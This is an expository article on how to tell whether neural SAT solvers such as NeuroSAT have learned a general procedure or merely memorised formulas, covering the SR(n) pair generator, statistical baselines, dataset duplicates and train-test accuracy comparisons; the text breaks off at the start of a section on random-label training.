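# Telling memorisation from generalisation in neural SAT solvers

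## Satisfiability, the networks that attempt it, and what memorising would mean

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, which means that any search problem whose answers are quick to check can be translated into SAT. Engineers therefore translate problems in hardware verification, planning or scheduling into formulas and pass them to general-purpose SAT solvers, the best of which handle millions of variables.

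A neural SAT solver is a neural network that learns the task from example formulas instead of following a hand-written algorithm. Such networks do not compete with conventional programs. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes the ones that do the whole job themselves as mainly of methodological interest and not yet practical for large formulas. The scientific reason to study them is to find out whether a network with a high score has learned a procedure that works on formulas in general, or has only stored something about the formulas in its training set. The score alone rarely shows which. SAT is well suited to this question because a computer can generate and correctly label any number of formulas, and changing a single symbol can reverse the right answer.

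### A formula solved by hand

Here is a small formula on three variables, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z)

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or ¬x. Each bracket is a clause, which holds if at least one of its literals is true. A formula is in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, if it consists of clauses that must all hold. We can consider only CNF formulas because every propositional formula has a CNF counterpart that is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

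To solve the formula, we can start by guessing that x is true. The second clause then has only one literal left that could make it hold, so z must be true. But that makes both literals of the fourth clause false, so x must be false. The first clause then forces y to be true, the third forces z to be true, and the fourth holds because x is false. The only satisfying assignment is x false, y true, z true.

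The forced steps in this argument are called unit propagation. When a clause has a single literal left, the solver makes that literal true and simplifies the remaining clauses. The Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm works the same way, by guessing, propagating and backing out of failed guesses. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) calls this algorithm the foundation of most modern complete solvers, which in principle always reach a definite answer.

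Deleting ¬x from the last clause leaves (¬z), so this time no guess is necessary. Since z must be false, the second clause forces x to be false and the third forces y to be false, which leaves nothing to satisfy the first. The formula is unsatisfiable, and adding more clauses cannot change that. A subset of clauses that is contradictory by itself is called an unsat core, so these four clauses are a core of any larger formula that contains them.

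"Satisfiable" is usually much easier to verify than "unsatisfiable". Three truth values are enough to show that the first formula is satisfiable, and one pass over the clauses confirms them. For a formula with n variables, the evidence is n truth values, however hard they were to find. Showing that a formula is unsatisfiable takes a proof that all 2ⁿ assignments fail, and with 40 variables there are more than a trillion. The proof can be short, as it was above, and it always is when no clause has more than two literals (the special case 2-SAT). *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) describes the test for this case. A clause (a ∨ b) yields the implications "if not a, then b" and "if not b, then a", and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when chains of such implications lead from some variable to its negation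 and back.

Nobody knows a comparable test for clauses of three literals. Proofs in the resolution system, which derives new clauses from old ones by one simple rule, can become very long. Peltonen and Wattenhofer cite the pigeonhole formulas as a standard hard case. These formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, which a person can immediately see is false.

Some conventional solvers therefore look only for satisfying assignments. Local search programs, for example, start from a random assignment and keep flipping variables until every clause holds. Mojžíšek and colleagues class them as incomplete because they can never prove that no satisfying assignment exists. This incompleteness is not memorisation, since local search programs have no training set.

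### NeuroSAT

Bünz and Lamm (2017) made a first attempt to teach the task to a graph network in *Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability*. They had tried networks built for the tree-shaped syntax of natural language and found them ineffective. They reasoned that CNF has no natural reading as a tree because the order of clauses carries no meaning. A graph neural network (GNN), which represents the formula as a graph and updates each node from its neighbours, reached roughly 65 to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A year later, both worked with Selsam and others on a second paper. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, which is still the reference architecture.

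NeuroSAT's input is a graph with one node for every literal and one for every clause. One kind of edge joins each literal to each clause that contains it, and a second kind joins each literal to its negation. The four-clause formula above becomes a graph with six literal nodes, four clause nodes, eight edges of the first kind and three of the second.

Every node carries a vector of 128 numbers. At the start all literals share one vector and all clauses share another, so the network has nothing but the shape of the graph to work with. It then runs a number of identical rounds. In each round the clauses update first and the literals second:

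$$(C^{(t+1)}, C_h^{(t+1)}) \leftarrow \mathbf{C}_u\big([\,C_h^{(t)},\ M^{\top}\mathbf{L}_{msg}(L^{(t)})\,]\big)$$

$$(L^{(t+1)}, L_h^{(t+1)}) \leftarrow \mathbf{L}_u\big([\,L_h^{(t)},\ \mathrm{Flip}(L^{(t)}),\ M\,\mathbf{C}_{msg}(C^{(t+1)})\,]\big)$$

L and C are the tables of literal and clause vectors after round t. M is a table with a one wherever a literal occurs in a clause and zeros elsewhere. L_msg and C_msg are small feed-forward networks that turn a node's vector into a message, and multiplying by M or its transpose adds up the messages that arrive at each node. Flip gives every literal the vector of its negation. C_u and L_u are LSTMs, recurrent units whose memory (C_h and L_h) carries over between rounds.

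After the first round on the four-clause formula, two literals can have different vectors only if they occur in different numbers of clauses. ¬x and z each occur in two, and the other four literals each occur in one. Later rounds add information from the neighbours' neighbours, and by the third round all six literals can have different vectors.

After the last round, another small network, L_vote, turns each literal's vector into a single number, which Selsam and colleagues call its vote. The output is the mean of all the votes, and a positive value indicates "satisfiable". Training reduces the cross-entropy between this output and each formula's correct one-bit label. The training signal contains no satisfying assignment and no hint of which clauses cause a contradiction.

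Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of random formulas of 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds per formula. The formulas came from their generator SR(n), which makes pairs of formulas that differ in the sign of one literal, one satisfiable and the other not. NeuroSAT was right on 85% of new 40-variable formulas. Because every node and every round uses the same weights, the trained network accepts formulas of any size and can run for any number of rounds.

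The design ensures that the output stays the same if someone renames the variables, reorders the clauses, reorders the literals inside a clause, or swaps a variable with its negation throughout the formula. None of these operations affects satisfiability either, so these symmetries discard no information relevant to it. Peltonen and Wattenhofer point out that the graph determines the formula up to such renamings and swaps, even without node labels, as long as it includes the edges between each literal and its negation.

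However, passing messages along the edges can miss information in the graph. Peltonen and Wattenhofer give two formulas on three variables, one satisfiable and one not, in which every clause has two literals and every literal occurs in exactly two clauses. All the literals start with the same vector and receive the same messages, so their vectors stay identical in every round, and NeuroSAT must give both formulas the same output however it is trained.

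NeuroSAT's built-in symmetries prevent it from storing a formula by the names of its variables. Anything it stores is the formula's structure, and one stored structure covers every version of the formula that the symmetries treat as equivalent. For 40 variables, renaming and sign-swapping alone can produce about 10⁶⁰ versions. Passing a renaming test is also no evidence that NeuroSAT has learned anything, because it would pass with random weights too.

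A transformer that takes the formula as a string of tokens has none of these symmetries built in. It treats x₃ and x₇ as different symbols, and the same clauses in another order as a different input. It has to learn the symmetries from data, if it learns them at all. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, shuffled the variable numbers in their training formulas so that training would cover every symbol.

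Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, measured how much a transformer's performance can depend on the names of propositions. Their standard transformer produced correct satisfying assignments for 95.62% of test formulas, which were general propositional formulas rather than CNF. When they renamed the propositions in the training data so that the names always first appeared in the same order, the figure fell to 41.57%. A variant with renaming built into its architecture, trained on the same renamed data, reached 98.03%. The order of clauses can matter too. Es-sebbani and colleagues gave several large language models 2-SAT problems in words and found that shuffling the clauses changed performance significantly for every family of formulas they tried.

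However, sensitivity to names is not always an error. In Işık and Li's tests, GPT-5.2 gave a correct assignment 99.73% of the time, although renaming the propositions in five-proposition formulas almost always changed which assignment it gave. Not all transformers work on text, either. *SATformer* (2022) uses vectors for whole clauses as its input tokens.

### Four hypotheses about a trained network

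If a network labels formulas well, at least four accounts could describe what it has learned, and a real network may fit a mixture of them.

*Instance memorisation* is storing the answers to particular training formulas. A network that does this might map the exact graph of the four-clause formula above to "satisfiable" because that was its label in training. Deleting the one literal, as before, produces a formula for which the network has no stored answer, so it can only guess.

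*Pattern memorisation* is recognising particular subformulas that recurred in training. If many unsatisfiable training formulas contained the core (x ∨ y), (¬x ∨ z), (¬y ∨ z), (¬z), a network could learn to detect that shape among hundreds of other clauses and answer "unsatisfiable" whenever it is present. This is better than a lookup table, and the inference is valid, since any formula that contains a contradiction is contradictory. But it does not help the network detect contradictions of another shape. Selsam and colleagues suspected this of NeuroUNSAT, a second network that they trained on formulas with a few recurring cores, writing that as far as they knew it was "simply memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs".

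A *distribution shortcut* is a statistical feature that predicts the label under one data generator but not for formulas in general. The best-known is the number of clauses per variable. Pan and colleagues note that random formulas with three literals per clause are very likely satisfiable when this ratio is well below 4.26 and very likely unsatisfiable when it is well above. A network can therefore do well on these formulas just by counting clauses and variables.

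Outside that generator, counting clauses per variable fails in both directions. With ten variables, there are 144 three-literal clauses that contain x, or 14.4 per variable, and setting x to true satisfies them all. The four-clause core in the previous example has only 1.33 clauses per variable but is contradictory. Unlike a memorised core, a shortcut has no logical connection with the answer, so it can be wrong even on formulas that fit it perfectly.

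The remaining possibility is a *general procedure*, a computation whose correctness does not depend on which formulas or patterns were in the training set. Unit propagation is one, though it is incomplete: it can make no progress on the first formula above without a guessed value for x. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, then analysed how it worked. They concluded that its first block collects the two literals of each clause, and that its second block in effect tries all 32 possible assignments and outputs "satisfiable" if any of them works. This method cannot extend to a sixth variable, but within its limits it is still a general procedure, because it works out each answer instead of recalling one from training.

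A trained network is usually checked by its accuracy on new formulas from the generator that produced the training set. This check excludes instance memorisation well, because a new formula is normally very unlikely to match one from training. Pan and colleagues trained on half a million formulas at a time and put the number of possible three-literal formulas at more than 10⁵⁶ for just six variables. Even after merging formulas that differ only in names, signs or order, far more than half a million remain. A pure lookup table would therefore score about 50% on a balanced test set, so NeuroSAT's 85% cannot come from one.

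The argument depends on that gap, which can disappear when formulas are very small. Palumbo and colleagues trained on 1.2 million formulas and removed duplicates only when the strings were identical. If the ten clauses are all different and each has two different variables, about 850 million such formulas are possible, but only around a quarter of a million if those that differ only by renaming variables or swapping their signs count as one. A graph network with NeuroSAT's symmetries could score highly on a test set of such formulas just by memorising their structures. Palumbo and colleagues used a transformer that reads formulas as text, so a renamed formula is at least a new string to it. They also base their case for a general procedure on inspecting the network, not on its 99.76% test accuracy.

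Test accuracy, the usual check, cannot detect the other two kinds of learning that fall short of a procedure. If the generator put the same few cores into the training formulas, or if the clause ratio predicted the label there, the same is true of the test formulas. Accuracy therefore stays high, as it would for a general procedure. NeuroUNSAT, the network suspected of memorising subgraphs, labelled every formula in its test set correctly.

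## Building data whose labels cannot be guessed from crude statistics

A generator can unintentionally leak its labels, for example through the ratio of clauses to variables in random three-literal formulas. Selsam and colleagues designed SR(n) so that such counts carry no information about the label. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) still uses SR(n) for one of its three generated datasets, with 40 to 200 variables per formula at the medium level.

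### How SR(n) makes a pair

The generator builds a formula on n variables one clause at a time. For each clause it first draws a length k:

$$k = 1 + \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.7) + \mathrm{Geo}(0.4)$$

The Bernoulli term is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. The geometric term is the number of tries needed for the first success when each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so it is at least 1 and averages 2.5. Clauses therefore have at least two literals and average 4.2. About 12% have two, 35% three, 21% four, and the rest five or more. Selsam and colleagues kept two-literal clauses rare because too many of them make the formulas easy.

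The generator then picks k different variables at random, negates each with probability one half, and adds the resulting clause to the formula. After each addition, it calls MiniSat, a conventional solver, to check whether the formula is still satisfiable. It stops at the first clause that makes the formula unsatisfiable. This formula is one member of the pair, and the generator makes the other by negating a single literal in the last clause.

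The second formula is always satisfiable. Before the last clause was added, some assignment satisfied every clause. That assignment must make every literal of the last clause false, since otherwise the whole formula would still be satisfiable. Negating any one of those literals makes the last clause true, so the same assignment satisfies the altered formula.

The four-clause formula solved by hand earlier can serve as a run in progress:

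(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z)

Suppose the generator has drawn four clauses whose only satisfying assignment is x false, y true, z true. It then draws (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z). All three literals are false under that assignment, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable and the generator stops. Negating the last literal gives (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z), which holds because z is true. The unsatisfiable and satisfiable formulas therefore share their first four clauses and differ only in the last literal of the fifth.

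With 40 variables, the formulas have almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, yet the two formulas in a pair differ by only one literal. Selsam and colleagues also tried an LSTM that read the clauses as a sequence, but it could not exceed 50% accuracy even on its own training set. MiniSat needs more than a hundred unit propagations on average to solve one of these formulas. The contradictions also usually involve many variables. In the medium SR dataset of *Unsat Core Prediction*, the formulas average 120 variables and their unsat cores average 99, although the smallest core involves only two.

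### What the pairing equalises

The two formulas in a pair have the same number of variables and clauses, the same clause lengths, and the same number of occurrences of each variable. The same variables also share clauses in both formulas. A classifier that ignores negation signs must therefore give both the same answer, which is right for exactly one of them. In the worked pair, both formulas have five clauses and eleven literals, with x and z occurring four times each and y three times.

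The signs do differ. In the unsatisfiable formula, z occurs twice plain and twice negated, while in the satisfiable one it occurs three times plain and once negated. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, used a measure of this imbalance:

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i}\left|\,0.5-\frac{P_i}{P_i+N_i}\right|$$

For each variable, P and N are the numbers of plain and negated occurrences. The measure is 0 if every variable occurs equally often with both signs, and 1 if every variable occurs with only one sign. In the worked pair, it is 0.11 for the unsatisfiable formula and 0.28 for the satisfiable one.

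Larger pairs should show the same bias. Every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes all the literals of the last clause false. Since a variable that appears mostly without negation is more likely to be true in such an assignment, the last clause tends to contain the rarer sign of each of its variables. Adding this clause therefore balances the signs a little, and negating one of its literals partly reverses the effect.

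The effect is tiny at realistic sizes. With 40 variables, each occurs about 25 times, so one changed sign moves the measure by at most 0.002. Random signs alone make it vary between formulas by about 0.02, so a classifier that used only this measure could reach about 52% accuracy. Mojžíšek and colleagues write that the SR design prevents learning from superficial features, and *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) claims that it makes sure none exist. That claim is exactly true of counts that ignore signs and very nearly true of simple counts that include them. A transformer that reads the clauses in order gets an extra clue, because the altered literal is always in the last clause, but shuffling the clauses removes that clue.

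Both formulas of a pair must go into the same split, training or test. Suppose the unsatisfiable one goes into training and the satisfiable one into the test set. A network that memorises training formulas and answers from the closest match will wrongly call the test formula unsatisfiable. A network that has learned the rule "a near-copy of a training formula has the opposite label" will be right. Neither has learned anything about satisfiability, but the first scores below 50% and the second above it. Separating the pairs also upsets the balance of counts within each split, which the pairs were made to provide.

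### The baseline to run first

The easiest check on any dataset is to train a simple classifier on summary statistics alone. This can be a logistic regression or a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees. *DaSAThco* (2025), a system for choosing solver settings, lists 21 features that could serve as inputs. They include the ratio of variables to clauses, the average and spread of clause lengths, how often variables occur, the share of literals that are not negated, and the share of variables that occur with only one sign. The classifier should use the same training and test sets as the network.

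On SR(n), the classifier should score about 50%, and a clearly higher score means the data contain a leak or split pairs. On unpaired data, the network has to beat the classifier's score, not 50%. The classifier's features should also match what the network can detect. Swapping a variable with its negation changes the overall share of un-negated literals, so NeuroSAT, whose output is unaffected by such swaps, cannot use that share, but a transformer can. The imbalance measure above stays the same under these swaps, so either network could use it.

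Fixing the ratio of clauses to variables is not enough to bring the baseline down to 50%. Xu and colleagues generated random formulas with three literals per clause at the ratio where half of them are satisfiable. This is the hardest region for conventional solvers, which took a median of 10 hours on the 600-variable formulas. For each size, from 100 to 600 variables, they trained a forest of 99 decision trees on 61 features, using 600 formulas for training and 400 for testing. Median accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 76.2% and showed no downward trend as the formulas grew. They left out features that could solve a formula outright. An earlier version of their classifier that included such features reached 86% at 400 variables, compared with 72.4% for the restricted one.

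Two of the 61 features gave most of this accuracy. One is the sign imbalance. The other measures how unevenly the solution's values depart from whole numbers in a relaxed version of the formula, where variables may take any value between 0 and 1. A three-leaf decision tree using only these two features, and trained only on 100-variable formulas, stayed above 65% accuracy at every size. It predicts "unsatisfiable" when the departures are fairly even and the signs are roughly balanced, and "satisfiable" otherwise. This baseline requires more than counting, because the relaxed version has to be solved with a linear program.

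A much older method, from Pennock and Stout's 1996 paper *Exploiting a Theory of Phase Transitions in Three-Satisfiability Problems*, needs no training on labels. It estimates the probability that a random assignment satisfies a given formula. A three-literal clause holds under 7/8 of all assignments, so m independent clauses would all hold with probability (7/8)ᵐ. Pennock and Stout corrected this figure for variables that clauses share, then called a formula satisfiable if its estimate was above the median. On formulas of 30 to 80 variables, they were right 68.6% of the time with a simple correction and 72.2% with a more thorough one. They also cite a calculation by Sandholm that takes only linear time and is right about 60% of the time.

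*Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (Cameron, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares NeuroSAT's architecture with the feature-based forest on the same data, with 10,000 formulas at each of eleven sizes. The network's accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 83.4% and averaged 77%, while the forest's ranged from 70.0% to 81.3% and averaged 73%. The forest was more accurate at 100 variables. A network that scores 75% on this kind of formula may therefore have learned little more than a statistical estimate. Bünz and Lamm's graph network has the same problem. They considered the clause-to-variable ratio a built-in classifier, so they fixed it within each dataset and balanced the labels. Their network's accuracy was then 65 to 70%, which is about what hand-made features achieve. NeuroSAT's 85% on 40-variable SR formulas is much stronger evidence of learning more than a statistical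 estimate, because the pairing keeps a count-based classifier's accuracy close to 50%.

### SimpleLogic: two ways of sampling one task

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed how well a network can do on leaky data without learning the task. They trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on a set of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives facts ("Alice is X"), rules ("if A and B, then C") and a query, and the network must decide whether the query follows. Such a rule is the clause (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C), and unit propagation alone can solve every problem. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that it carried out this procedure without error for up to ten steps of inference, which showed that the network was large enough for the task.

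Two methods were used to sample problems from SimpleLogic. Rule-Priority (RP) draws the facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first labels each statement true or false and then draws facts and rules that agree with those labels. Either method can produce every problem in SimpleLogic. Each training run used equal numbers of problems at each inference depth from zero to six steps. LP* is a variant of LP in which true statements tend to have more alternative proofs. Balanced RP is explained below.

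| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| RP | LP | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| LP | LP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| LP | RP | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |
| Balanced RP | LP | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.1% | 68.1% |

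A correct procedure would work equally well whichever sampler produced the problem. BERT was almost perfect on new problems from the sampler it was trained on, but not much better than guessing on some problems from the other. Training on both samplers fixed this, but BERT failed again on problems from LP*, a slightly altered sampler.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "yes". In the RP data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules had that answer, compared with 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. Similarly, adding a clause can never make an unsatisfiable CNF formula satisfiable, so longer formulas are more likely to be unsatisfiable.

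To remove this feature, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until "yes" and "no" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. About 90% of the problems lie in that range, and balancing the rest would have taken too much computing time. On the balanced test data, the original network's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, so it had been using the number of rules. A network trained on balanced data scored 68.1% instead of 57.3% on LP at six steps, which is still far from solving the task.

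They argue that nobody can remove all such features, because there are too many to list and removing several at once soon requires too many samples. The features include the number of facts, the average length of the rules, any combination of these, and others too complicated for a person to think of. If a fraction p of the problems with some feature value have the answer "yes", balancing them without shrinking the dataset takes about 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many samples. Among RP problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. Fixing the average rule length as well raises the factor to 20, and also fixing the number of rules raises it to 55.6.

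The argument that balancing is impractical applies to balancing by discarding examples. SR(n) discards nothing, because it builds each formula together with a partner that has the opposite label and the same counts when signs are ignored. This balances all such counts, in every combination. Zhang and colleagues allow for such cases, since they claim only that statistical features appear in data not constructed adversarially. Their first reason still applies to SR(n), however, because some complicated feature that depends on the signs could predict the label without being a general procedure, and no list of baseline features can rule this out.

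### Query containment: multiplying solved examples

Rewriting is an appealing way to get labelled data because a solver has to label only a few examples. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) tested this method on an NP-complete problem from database theory. The task is to decide whether every result of one query is also a result of another, on every possible database.

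Yehuda and colleagues drew a balanced set of query pairs and labelled them with a theorem prover. They then made a chain of 99 more pairs from each one, applying at each step up to three random rewrites that cannot change the label. For example, if the first query is contained in the second, merging two of the first query's variables keeps it contained. They trained five recurrent networks on 15 million of these pairs. On 500,000 test pairs, made by the same rewriting from new starting pairs, the networks averaged 94.2%.

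The networks were less accurate on two other test sets. One contained all 537 million query pairs with two conditions in each query, and always answering "no" would have scored above 90% on it. The other contained 250,000 balanced pairs of long queries, which the researchers drew directly and labelled with a solver, and accuracy on it was lower still. Yehuda and colleagues concluded that the networks had exploited some property of the generation method, but they did not identify the property. Query length may also explain part of the drop, since one set had only very short queries and the other only long ones. The earlier test set, which started from new pairs, had not exposed the problem.

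### A theorem about fast generators

Yehuda and colleagues also proved that some bias is unavoidable for any fast generator, meaning a program that uses random bits to produce a problem and its correct label in time at most polynomial in the problem's size. No such program can produce every instance of an NP-complete problem, unless NP = coNP. For SAT, NP = coNP would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability that a computer can check quickly, which most researchers believe is false.

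The proof uses the generator's random bits as evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable. Because the generator is fast, anyone who has the bits can quickly rerun it and check that it produces the same formula with the label "unsatisfiable". If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, each would have a short proof of this kind, and NP would equal coNP.

The formulas that a fast generator produces therefore form an easier problem than SAT, because both answers, satisfiable and unsatisfiable, always have short proofs. This problem can still be hard. Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial NP-hard problem in which the first bit of any long instance from a fast generator almost always reveals its label. They suspect that many natural problems have milder versions of this flaw, but they have not proved it.

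The theorem does not directly cover NeuroSAT's training data. Selsam and colleagues describe drawing each pair of problems afresh and checking it with MiniSat, although Yehuda and colleagues cite NeuroSAT as an example of producing more labelled examples by rewriting existing ones. MiniSat is a complete solver and can take exponential time, so SR(n) is not a fast generator in the theorem's sense. The theorem also concerns how running time grows with problem size, so it has no consequences for a fixed size such as 40 variables.

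The slow method is practical for small formulas. According to *Neural heuristics for SAT solving* (2020), MiniSat solves an SR formula in 0.007 seconds at 30 variables, 0.137 seconds at 110 and 3.4 seconds at 150. Calling it once for each of a million formulas would take about two hours at 30 variables and 39 days at 150. The theorem matters more to anyone who wants large formulas for training and tries to avoid the solver by rewriting formulas or building them around a known answer.

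SR(n) uses a solver to generate formulas, but it cannot produce every possible formula. It never produces a clause with only one literal. Removing the last clause from any of its unsatisfiable formulas makes it satisfiable, so none contains two separate contradictions. Each of its satisfiable formulas can be made unsatisfiable by changing one literal. Accuracy on SR(n) therefore measures performance on formulas close to the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable, which are a demanding test but not a representative sample of all formulas.

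### Duplicates under other names

Balanced labels do not help if the test formulas are copies of training formulas, and with small formulas copies are easy to miss. The rough figures given earlier, for formulas of ten different two-literal clauses on five variables, come from a short count. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five variables and 4 ways to place the negations, which makes 40 possible clauses. The number of formulas is the number of ways to choose ten of these:

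$$\binom{40}{10} = 847{,}660{,}528$$

There are 5! = 120 ways to rename five variables and 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose which of them to swap with their negations, which gives 3,840 combinations. Each formula therefore has at most 3,840 versions, and dividing the number of formulas by 3,840 gives about 221,000 types. The true number is a little over 240,000 because some formulas have fewer versions. For instance, swapping x with ¬x in (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) and then exchanging y and z gives the same formula back.

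Palumbo and colleagues trained their 2-SAT transformer on 1.2 million formulas of this size, after removing only what they call syntactic duplicates. If that means identical strings, the filter removes very little, because the same ten clauses can be written in 3.6 million different orders.

Palumbo and colleagues' description of the dataset does not make clear whether a clause could occur twice in one of the ten-clause formulas. If it could not, the 1.2 million training formulas would have contained about five versions of each type on average, and more than nine-tenths of the test formulas would be renamed or reordered training formulas. If it could, there would be more than two million types and the overlap would be smaller.

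The remedy is to reduce each formula to a standard form before splitting the data. For five variables, a program can write out all 3,840 versions of a formula, sort the clauses in each, and keep the version that comes first alphabetically. Two formulas are the same up to renaming exactly when their standard forms match. Keeping one formula of each type, or at least putting all its versions into the same split, ensures that no test formula is a renamed training formula. Trying every renaming is infeasible at 40 variables, but programs that test whether two graphs have the same structure can usually detect the duplicates. The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test is a rougher check that is also useful for networks like NeuroSAT. It repeatedly colours each node of a formula's graph according to the colours of its neighbours. If two formulas end up with the same collection of colours, NeuroSAT must give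 them the same output.

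## Testing whether the network has stored individual formulas

If the test set contains no renamed copies of training formulas, a network cannot solve a test formula by recalling a training one. Stored answers then raise its accuracy only on the training set, so the simplest check is to compare its accuracy on the two sets.

Suppose a network has stored the answers to a fraction s of its training formulas and gets the rest right as often as it gets new formulas right. Then

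$$A_{train} = s + (1-s)\,A_{test}, \qquad s = \frac{A_{train}-A_{test}}{1-A_{test}}$$

This estimate is rough. It counts anything that works only on the training set, including chance regularities, as stored. It is also too high if the network mainly stores the formulas that its procedure gets wrong.

For NeuroSAT, the estimate of s is about zero. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) retrained it for 60 passes over formulas of 10 to 40 variables in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. It scored 89.0% on the training set and 89.1% on new formulas. Even if it had scored 0.2 percentage points higher on the training set than on new formulas, s would be below 2%, despite the 60 passes.

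The comparison is more informative if the experimenter repeats it with larger and larger training sets. A network that relies on storage must store a separate answer for each formula, while a general procedure needs no more room for a million formulas than for a thousand. A network that only stores answers should therefore fit the training set less and less well as it grows, while its test accuracy stays at 50%.

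### Forty pairs of quantified formulas

*Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports results that fit this description for 2QBF, a harder problem than SAT. A quantified Boolean formula marks each variable with "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). In 2QBF, the two-level version, the task is to decide whether, for every setting of the ∀-variables, some setting of the ∃-variables makes all the clauses hold.

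One of their examples is ∀x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z). If x and y are both false, z must be true to satisfy the first clause and false to satisfy the second. The formula is therefore false, and this setting of x and y is a witness.

Yang and colleagues adapted NeuroSAT's architecture to such formulas, with separate networks for the two kinds of variable. Each clause had two literals from a set of eight ∀-variables and three from a set of ten ∃-variables. The generator made pairs much as SR(n) does, always negating an ∃-literal to get the satisfiable partner. The researchers trained on 40, 80 or 160 pairs and tested on 600 new ones. The table gives training accuracy and then test accuracy, averaged over the two labels.

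| Rounds | 40 pairs | 80 pairs | 160 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% / 52% | 96% / 49% | 80% / 50% |
| 16 | 100% / 50% | 96% / 52% | 79% / 51% |
| 32 | 100% / 50% | 98% / 51% | 82% / 51% |

With 40 pairs, training accuracy was between 94% and 100% for each label separately. The 600 test pairs contain 1,200 formulas, so a network that guesses would score within

$$1.96\sqrt{0.25/1200} \approx 0.028$$

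of 50% in 95% of such tests, or roughly between 47% and 53%. All nine test results lie in that range. The figures for single labels vary more, but only because some networks favoured one answer. One that was right on 68% of the satisfiable formulas was right on only 32% of the unsatisfiable ones, so it answered "satisfiable" about 68% of the time whichever formula it received.

By the estimate above, the networks had stored more than 90% of the formulas in the 40-pair set but only about 60% in the 160-pair set, although the number stored rose from under 80 to about 190. A shortage of weights is unlikely to explain the lower percentage, because 320 labels amount to only 320 bits and a network of NeuroSAT's size has about half a million weights. It is more likely that the networks were hard to train to distinguish so many pairs of nearly identical formulas.

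Yang and colleagues conjecture that current graph networks cannot learn to reason about unsatisfiability. They compare the network's computation to local search, which cannot prove unsatisfiability. A 2QBF solver needs such proofs for either answer, because even a "yes" requires ruling out every possible witness.

The simpler explanation is that the training sets were tiny. The largest had 320 formulas (160 pairs), while NeuroSAT trained on millions and could not be expected to learn SAT from so few. The study therefore shows that these networks stored their training formulas, but not that they would have done so with enough data.

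Two other experiments in the same study suggest that the size of the training set matters. In one, the network predicted the witness for unsatisfiable formulas. With eight rounds, increasing the training set from 160 to 640 formulas lowered accuracy per variable on the training set from 100% to 82% and raised it on new formulas from 64% to 69%, but with 16 or 32 rounds, accuracy on new formulas hardly changed. In the other, networks trained on 2,000 formulas ranked candidate witnesses for a conventional 2QBF solver. One such ranking cut the solver's average number of steps from 22.0 to 13.8 on unsatisfiable training formulas, and from 21.9 to 14.0 on new unsatisfiable ones. That network clearly learned something that generalised to new formulas, though its task was easier and its training signal much richer than one bit per formula.

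The obvious next experiment is to repeat the original one with a hundred thousand pairs or more. This would take little compute, since a program can label a formula with 18 variables by trying all 262,144 assignments.

The LSTM that Selsam and colleagues used as a control never got above 50% accuracy, even on its own training set. A network scores exactly 50% if it gives the same answer to both formulas in every SR pair, which easily happens because the two are nearly identical. The result is evidence that not every trainable network can fit SR data, whether by storing formulas or by using crude statistics. It is weak evidence about what NeuroSAT stored, because a graph network may be able to store formulas that an LSTM cannot. Training the same LSTM on 40 pairs would have been a useful test of whether it could store such formulas at all.

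### Training on random labels

Training a network on random labels is a more direct way to measure how much it can store. The experimenter replaces the correct labels with coin flips and trains as before. No procedure can predict the coin flips, so the network can reach training accuracy clearly above 50% only by storing the labels.

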